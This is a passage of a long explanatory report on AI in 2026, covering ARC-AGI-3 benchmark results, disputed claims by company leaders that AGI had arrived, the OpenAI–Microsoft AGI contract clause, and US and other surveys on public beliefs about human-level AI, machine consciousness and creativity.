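In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests only whether an AI can learn something new as efficiently as a person can. This focus follows Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The test consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

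To score well, an AI has to win in few moves. Its score for each level is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²,

with an upper limit to stop one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%.

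Only moves count. The AI can think for as long as it likes between them, just as a person can.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% therefore describes the testers as a group, and a typical tester probably couldn't finish every game. The human figure in the formula is also the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. An AI that scores 100% has matched reasonably successful players on every game, so it has done better than most of the people who took the test.

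### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. The table gives some later results, all from 2026.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
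| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Fable's 97.7% is unlabeled on that page, but it can't be the standard score if the standard score was 81.2%.

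The setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted setup saves that hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argued for the adapted setup. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard setup, without any company's special settings, made comparisons fair. Since September, it has published results from both setups.

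The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers had no notepad but did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

An odd result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests how much the lost reasoning matters. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its hidden reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with a little of it switched on, possibly because without hidden reasoning the model does more of its working in its replies, which it keeps. In the adapted setup, it scored above 96% at every level of reasoning.

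The foundation distinguishes these general memory settings from software written specially for the games, which it excludes from the official scores. When researchers built such software around Opus 4.6 in an early experiment, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The software mainly reflected its designers' cleverness, as the ANALOGY program had in the 1960s. The private games also differ considerably from the public ones, which makes them harder to train for, although the foundation can't see everything developers train their models on.

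In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra doesn't seem to play the games the way people do. It kept track of objects by their coordinates and invented a compact, algebra-like notation for its plans. It also cost about 19 times as much as a person. A run through the 55 games used for testing commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers received roughly $18 for each game they completed. Astra would exceed the forecasting panel LEAP's cost limit of five times the human price if that limit applied to these games.

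### Why a perfect score does not settle the question

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small sample of those skills. They have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a person starting a new job often faces changing rules and goals that nobody has agreed on. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but also denied that it proved AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

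*A Definition of AGI* gives a rough idea of how much of human ability such a test covers. It places the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points. If GPT-5 had earned the other three and improved at nothing else, its total would have risen from 57% to 60%. A model that can learn unfamiliar games has probably improved in other areas too, but a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't show which ones.

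The foundation designs its tests to be replaced. It says they are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. A forecaster can predict when AI will get a perfect score on one version, but that date is weak evidence of when the gap will close. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an AI to invent new ideas.

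## September 2026: what happened when company leaders said AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips Astra was trained on, posted on X that "AGI has arrived."

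A few days later, the AGI Society (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone who had forecast AGI without defining it therefore could not tell whether the forecast had come true.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. He questioned whether it had arrived, since his computer couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

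In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

In the same interview, Brockman praised Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a test, but he didn't propose a test for AGI himself. The closest he came was to say that a real AI can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether it keeps what it learns in its parameters or in written notes. Like most definitions of AGI, this one concerns what a machine does and not how it works, but it sets no threshold for how well the machine must do it.

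吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), separates the claim that Astra is AGI from the claim that the AGI era has begun. Someone who chose a definition of AGI could test the first claim. The claim about an era is a historical judgement, which the speaker can reinterpret in many ways.

Huang had less room to back away from his claim, because his post credited a particular model. His earlier definitions of AGI had kept changing. In 2024, 吴 recounts, he said AI might reach AGI within five years if that meant passing almost every exam designed for people. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. According to R&D World, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One lucky success would meet that standard, which is far lower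 than the one in OpenAI's charter. He had also called the AGI milestone senseless on a recent earnings call, as TechSpot reported in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Huang also had money at stake. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and Nvidia has yet to book the sales of those 400,000 chips. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Their interests are a good reason to want a test that somebody else can run, though they don't make the claim false.

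People at OpenAI were more restrained. The company's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns in AI development to become common.

Reporters soon supplied the missing definition. The Next Web reported that Brockman had used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it gave as systems "generally smarter than humans", but the charter's definition doesn't contain those words. They appeared in the outlet's first story, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), as the journalist's account of OpenAI's view, next to quotations from Brockman that don't include them. The AGI Society is therefore probably right that he gave no definition.

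### Comparing Astra with older tests

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so the society collected the tests they had proposed since 1950 and looked for evidence about Astra for each one.

Most of the direct evidence came from recent benchmarks. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. It did worse on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks (59.3%), and on AutomationBench, which 吴 considers closer to real office work (41.4%). 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when a task has clear rules and a checkable answer, but still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague.

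The older tests provided much less evidence. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. That is reasonable for the imitation game, since GPT-4.5 had already fooled most judges, although a more capable model isn't necessarily better at passing for a person. The society's historical list also includes Nilsson's employment test and the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

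It would also be a mistake in this comparison to credit one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then put into a form a computer could check. Whether this result counts depends on the definition, since Metaculus requires a single system to meet all of its criteria, while AI Impacts considers what machines in general can do.

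TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. That score would have been especially relevant because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work. A high score would not have proved that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, because a benchmark covers only a sample of it, but it would have been better evidence for Brockman's opinion than a score on maths problems or video games.

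### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He referred to his own criteria, which he had used in a bet.

Marcus and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, at odds of 10 to 1. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was the more optimistic about AI. They chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Some are tasks many people can do, such as following the plot of a new film or writing an accurate obituary. Three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must do at least one of those to reach eight.

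When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes his comment. One of the tasks is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and Astra soon did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The task covers proofs in general, so one success doesn't complete it, but completing it no longer looks far off.

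Forrester, a research company, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as having the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks, some of them closer to superintelligence. Forrester had the order wrong, because Marcus agreed to the tasks almost a year before the definition appeared, but it was right that the two standards are far apart. An AI could have every ability in the definition and still, like most well-educated adults, be unable to write a prize-winning novel.

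Marcus and Brundage described eight successes as strong evidence of general intelligence. That makes the list more useful for confirming AGI than for ruling it out, since an AI that managed only six might still be as capable as most people.

The table compares Astra with several standards, using the evidence available in September 2026.

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, on the Levels of AGI grid | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Met |
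| Turing's 1950 forecast | An earlier GPT model fooled most judges | Almost certainly met |
| OpenAI's charter | No GDPval score at launch | Unknown |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learned unfamiliar games efficiently, but most other skills untested | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | No task clearly completed, and eight needed | Not met |
| Metaculus, stronger question | No qualifying demonstration | Not met |

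By the two easiest standards, Brockman and Huang were right but late. By the two hardest, they were early.

Forecasters with written criteria could respond to Astra by changing their dates. Between June and October, the median date for Metaculus' stronger question moved earlier by more than two years, though other advances during those months probably contributed. The question stayed open, and nobody had to decide whether Huang's post had settled it.

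### Earlier claims that AGI was already here

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived years before Brockman and Huang said it had. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had based their 2023 claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser after Astra's release. He argues that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

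This claim about how language models work doesn't apply to people. Musser points out that people who lose the ability to use words through brain damage can still be able to do maths, play chess or compose music. If Agüera y Arcas is right, machines became general by a route that human minds don't depend on.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues also argued that AGI was already here. Unlike Huang's post, arguments like theirs contain specific claims that critics can dispute.

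Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies adopted the term, considers today's models inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning, but Bach's standard is well above human level.

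Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it did only things he could do himself, but faster. That shows at most that Astra isn't superhuman. His other criticism, that it lacks a creative spark, is more relevant to whether it matches people.

Goertzel also considers the human level "an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think that people have the highest possible intelligence. He expected machines to reach that level and then surpass it. An arbitrary point can still be worth forecasting. The voting age of 18 is arbitrary, but a party planning a campaign needs to know how many people will have reached it. Employers have a similar reason to care when a machine becomes as good as their employees.

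Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Someone who uses the word in either sense would take Huang to be claiming far more than that a model can do office work. Benchmark scores couldn't settle a claim about consciousness.

### A definition with money attached

OpenAI and Microsoft had more reason than most to define AGI because their contracts depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies.

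| Agreement | What depended on AGI | How the companies would recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Which technologies OpenAI would license | No public test |
| 2023 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it |
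| April 2026 | Nothing | No test needed |

The $100 billion was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. The Information, a technology news site, revealed this profit-based definition in December 2024. It is far easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it has almost nothing to do with human ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everybody needed, or build a human-level system and earn much less if competitors with similar systems drove down the price.

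Under the October 2025 terms, whether AGI had arrived was again a matter of judgement. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A formal declaration could therefore have ended Microsoft's access several years early.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may also sell its products through any cloud provider. It will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

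The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it specifies that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The Decoder also reported that it had ended, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. Brockman gave his opinion of Astra about four months after the clause ended, when nobody's rights depended on whether he was correct.

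### Two explanations for the vagueness

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares working towards AGI to driving towards a region with loose boundaries. A driver who is far away can head in the right direction without knowing exactly where the region begins, and the boundary matters only once they are close. On this view, researchers could reasonably forecast AGI for decades without defining it precisely, and the arguments of September 2026 would be a sign that AI was close to AGI.

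Brockman's remarks fit this comparison. He was unsure only whether the threshold lay at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, a range small enough for a forecaster in 2016 to ignore.

But the comparison works only if the region is much smaller than the distance to it, and AI researchers' answers suggest that it wasn't. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the forecast dates for AI being able to do every task and every occupation were 75 years apart, and the nearer date was 45 years away, so the region was wider than the distance to its nearest edge. Even if the wording of the questions caused most of that gap, anyone who used such forecasts to plan a career or a pension system needed to know which event they referred to.

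In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term stays vague because vagueness is useful. They find that definitions mostly suit the financial interests of those trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of enthusiasts. They argue that the promise of AGI attracts private investment and public money, helps companies avoid accountability, and gives politicians a reason to put off hard problems such as climate change, which AGI will supposedly solve. They say its effects on policy include support for Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, and for a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

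The contracts are good evidence for part of this argument. When OpenAI and its investors needed a precise definition, they wrote one around a number that protected the investors' returns. Huang's changing definitions also fit the argument. It is harder to explain why OpenAI would leave such a useful word out of its launch posts. According to 吴, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch and had come close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing.

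Hanna and Bender's argument also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell can't agree on a definition. Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Wang disagreed because intelligence has several aspects, and each thought a different one mattered most. The essay is even weaker on the technology. In June 2025 Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Whatever the method, Astra's results in mathematics and unfamiliar games show that it can do much more than that description suggests. This mistake doesn't undermine their point about the term, because salespeople can find a word useful even when the product is good.

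Both explanations are probably partly right. Researchers didn't need to invent the vagueness, but a company that benefits from it has little reason to remove it. If Irving is right, people should define AGI more precisely as it gets closer, because they will need to, whereas Hanna and Bender's explanation implies that precise definitions should appear mainly where a contract requires them.

Benaich published the *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" prediction, which Lee criticised for having no definition, a month after Huang's post. The prediction implies that AGI hadn't yet arrived, so Benaich's standard must be higher than Huang's, but readers can't tell by how much. AGI had already arrived by the standard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used, but to meet Marcus and Brundage's in time, AI would need at least eight successes within about fifteen months.

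## Opinion surveys: what the public believes about human-level AI, consciousness and creativity

In 2018, eight years before Brockman and Huang announced the arrival of AGI, the typical American expected something like human-level AI within about a decade. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults that year and published the results in 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* presents the respondents' forecasts.

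Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that outperform the median person at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today". The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ran from 30% to 70%. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method of the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the public gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers in that survey.

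Part of that 35-year gap probably comes from the definition. Most people can't perform surgery or write software, so a machine needs very little skill to beat the median human at either. The researchers had to imagine machines that do every task better and for less money than the people who do it as a job.

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions mattered much, partly because the gap seemed too large for wording to explain. But AI Impacts produced gaps of 69 to 104 years among researchers by asking about occupations instead of tasks. Zhang and Dafoe also cited a small pilot survey from July 2017, in which Americans gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. They said the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording they printed asks about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also a much easier target.

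A study by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, is better evidence that the public expected AI sooner. The median expert gave 2061 as the 50% date, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039. The form of Zhang and Dafoe's question can't explain the early dates either, because they asked for probabilities, and researchers asked for probabilities give later dates than researchers asked for years.

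People who expected HLMI soon did not necessarily look forward to it. In the 2018 survey, 34% thought it would harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might cause extinction. Just over a quarter expected it to be good for humanity.

The Sentience Institute found that the public's forecasts also depend on what the target is called. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports the first three rounds of the institute's survey, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 US respondents in total. The median forecast was two years for "AGI" but five years for "human-level AI". The median for superintelligence, which is supposed to be far beyond human level, was also five years. Respondents evidently did not rank these milestones by difficulty as an AI researcher would.

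### The public becomes the cautious group

By 2026 members of the public were forecasting slower progress than experts, at least in software. In its April and May survey of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median member of the public answered 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

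The same members of the public expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. If Ramez Naam's estimate for the best models of September is roughly right, AI reached the eight-hour milestone more than ten years before the public expected.

This does not strictly contradict the forecasts of 2018, since a machine could beat the median human at programming and still be unable to finish work that takes an expert programmer a day. But other signs suggest that the public has been slow to revise its expectations. The institute asked its panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. The average answer rose by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and only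 0.07 among the public.

A national poll found a similar pattern. YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Respondents compared AI with "people who do these things professionally", both now and a decade from now. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, at least as good as the professionals.

| Ability | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
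| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Creating visual art | 41% | 44% |
| Writing novels | 33% | 38% |
| Composing music | 30% | 35% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 21% | 27% |

The two columns are surprisingly similar. About 750 people rated each ability, so differences of a few points mean little. Driving was the only one of the 22 abilities to rise by more than ten points. Taken literally, the answers mean Americans expect ten more years of AI development to change very little. Yet Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

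Some respondents may have been judging whether a machine ought to do these things. Someone who thinks a good novel has to come from a person's own experience would rate AI as worse than novelists no matter how much its prose improved. This can't explain the answers about translation, where most people already rated AI at least as good as professionals. Many people may find it hard to imagine how a technology they know will improve, and so give the same answer about future AI as about current AI.

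### Intelligence and experience

Someone can believe that AI will write better software than people without believing it will feel anything. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, such as reason, plan and learn. Philosophers call a system phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person with toothache but presumably not for a calculator. A newborn baby is probably conscious without being highly intelligent, and *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a definition of consciousness that allows for this.

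Alexander also argues that asking a chatbot whether it is conscious doesn't show whether it is. Chatbots imitate the writing of people, who almost always describe themselves as conscious, while AI companies make their products deny it. Both influences affect the answer regardless of whether the chatbot is conscious.

The best-known survey on the subject is by Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and Stephen Fleming of University College London. In 2023 they asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% chose a number higher than 1.

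That outlet's headline is wrong about who took part, because Colombatto and Fleming recruited a sample of Americans, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also overstates what participants believed, as does Colombatto's comment in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". The 67% includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100, who may only have meant that AI consciousness isn't quite impossible.

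In July and August 2024, a follow-up study put the same question to 410 people in the United States (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*). This time 57% chose a number above 1, giving ChatGPT some chance of consciousness, but the median answer across all respondents was 6 and the average was 21.5. Among those who answered above 1, the average works out at about 37, still well below the middle of the scale.

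The share choosing a number above 1 therefore fell by ten points in about a year, while chatbots became more capable. The second study included an extra task, but that probably didn't cause the fall, since people who did the task first gave slightly higher ratings. A stricter attention check may have contributed. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed too many simple questions about what they had just seen. On a 100-point scale, a careless answer is nearly always above 1, so excluding careless people lowers the share above 1.

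*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and better-educated people were slightly more sceptical, and people on the political right were slightly less sceptical.

A more direct question produces a much smaller number. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 18.8% thought that some existing AI was sentient.

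| Survey | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2023 | 300, US | ChatGPT's consciousness, from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 2024 | 410, US | The same | 57% above 1 |
| Polish study | 1,736, Poland | The same | 74% above 1 |
| Sentience Institute, 2021 and 2023 | 3,500 over three rounds, US | Whether any AI is sentient now | 18.8% said yes |

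Most people don't firmly rule out that ChatGPT has some kind of experience, but only about one in five Americans says that any AI is sentient. These findings are compatible, and a journalist could base a headline on either.

Polls about the future show no more agreement. In April 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems "will eventually develop consciousness". No more than 28% chose any one answer.

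### Do heavy users attribute more?

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it conscious. Colombatto took this to show that "a conversation alone" can persuade people that a machine has a mind. That may be true, but their survey can't establish it, because people who already think of a chatbot as a sort of companion may use it more for that reason.

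If using chatbots does change people's minds, the belief should be spreading. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half now use chatbots and a quarter do so daily. The fall from 67% to 57% between 2023 and 2024 casts doubt on any simple link, though neither study includes people who began using chatbots since then.

It is also unclear whether people who attribute consciousness to AI are mistaken. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, treated AI's inability to feel genuine emotions as a fact when it tested Americans' knowledge of AI, and many respondents gave the answer it counted as correct. Most experts deny that today's systems are conscious, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that neither the experts nor anyone else knows whether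 they are.

### Most people keep the two apart

The 2024 study also tested whether people distinguish between intelligence and experience. Respondents rated ChatGPT on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The Sentience Institute's respondents likewise rated AI much higher for analytic thinking than for feelings.

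People's ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness also followed their ratings of its experience much more closely than their ratings of its intelligence. We would expect this if they understood the question roughly as a philosopher would. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey that asked which features of a chatbot's replies made it seem conscious. Expressing emotion or reflecting on its own thinking mattered more than apparent knowledge. The same feature could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

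The distinction between intelligence and consciousness affects what people do. Colombatto and colleagues asked respondents which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT but really came from people who had taken the quiz before. Respondents who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed more of the advice. Those who rated it as more conscious did not follow more of it, although they said they trusted ChatGPT more in general.

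CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People can have this fear without believing that machines have feelings, because a system needs only the ability to plan and act, which people already attribute to chatbots.

The typical respondent in these studies readily calls a machine clever without supposing that it feels anything. This weakens Blaise Agüera y Arcas's explanation for the confusion over AGI, which is that many people who ask about it really want to know whether a machine is conscious, though some surely do. It is less certain that people would still separate intelligence from feeling in a machine that matched them at everything. The Sentience Institute's respondents gave a median of five years for both human-level AI and sentient AI, so perhaps they expect the two to arrive together.

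### Creativity and other human abilities

Americans are more worried about what AI will do to human abilities than impressed by its creativity. In spring 2026, only 38% of YouGov's respondents trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to create original ideas, while 52% trusted it not much or not at all. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult citizens that August, found that 42% thought AI had so far been bad for creative culture, such as art, music and film, and 32% thought it had been good.

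The most detailed figures on how the public expects AI to affect human abilities come from a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report whether 5,023 US adults thought the increased use of AI would make people better or worse at four things. The table gives the results. Most of the respondents not counted in the table were not sure.

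| Ability | Better | Worse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| Making difficult decisions | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 29% | 38% | 15% |

More people expected harm than improvement in every case, though the margin was much narrower for solving problems. The Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports the same pattern in a later survey, where majorities were negative about creative thinking and relationships but views of the other two were more balanced.

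In spring 2026, the LEAP panel considered how the same four abilities would change over the next 20 years. Among experts, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58.3% and 36.9%. But 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute's summary omits the answers on creative thinking, the ability that worried Pew's respondents most.

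The panel's members of the public were noticeably more hopeful about problem-solving than Pew's respondents, 29% of whom expected improvement. This may be partly because of the longer time span and partly because the panellists answer surveys about AI every month, which suggests they are interested in it.

Experts who expect problem-solving to improve and members of the public who expect it to get worse may also mean different things by it. A doctor with a good AI assistant will probably solve more of her patients' problems, even if she becomes worse at solving them alone. Neither Pew nor the institute specified whether people would be using the ability with AI's help. The AI Impacts surveys avoid the equivalent ambiguity about machines by specifying that they are "unaided".

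### What might have caused these beliefs

The surveys measured what people believe at a time when companies and journalists often talk about machines matching humans. They can't show that this talk caused the beliefs, because none of them varied what respondents had heard about human-level AI before answering.

The Sentience Institute's repeated survey comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to attribute more of a mind to AI and to care more about its welfare. ChatGPT's release during that period could have caused the change, either by prompting a great deal of talk about AGI or by giving millions of people their first fluent conversation with a machine.

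Age differences in Pew's survey are just as hard to interpret. Among adults under 30, 62% had heard or read a lot about AI and 61% expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures were 32% and about four in ten. Hearing more about AI may explain why young adults are more pessimistic about human creativity, but they also use AI more, and many are students, who may have seen classmates use chatbots to write their essays.

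The reasons people gave Pew fit this second explanation better. Among those who considered AI a high risk to society, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and connections. Someone can worry about losing a skill through lack of practice without comparing people with machines.

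## Experiments: how comparison with AI changes what people think of human minds

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether talk of human-level AI changes people's beliefs, because researchers decide at random who hears about AI. In most experiments so far, people read an article, watch a video or look at a picture for a few minutes, then answer questions about humans.

The effects are mostly small. Psychologists often report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group has about a 56% chance of outscoring a random member of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

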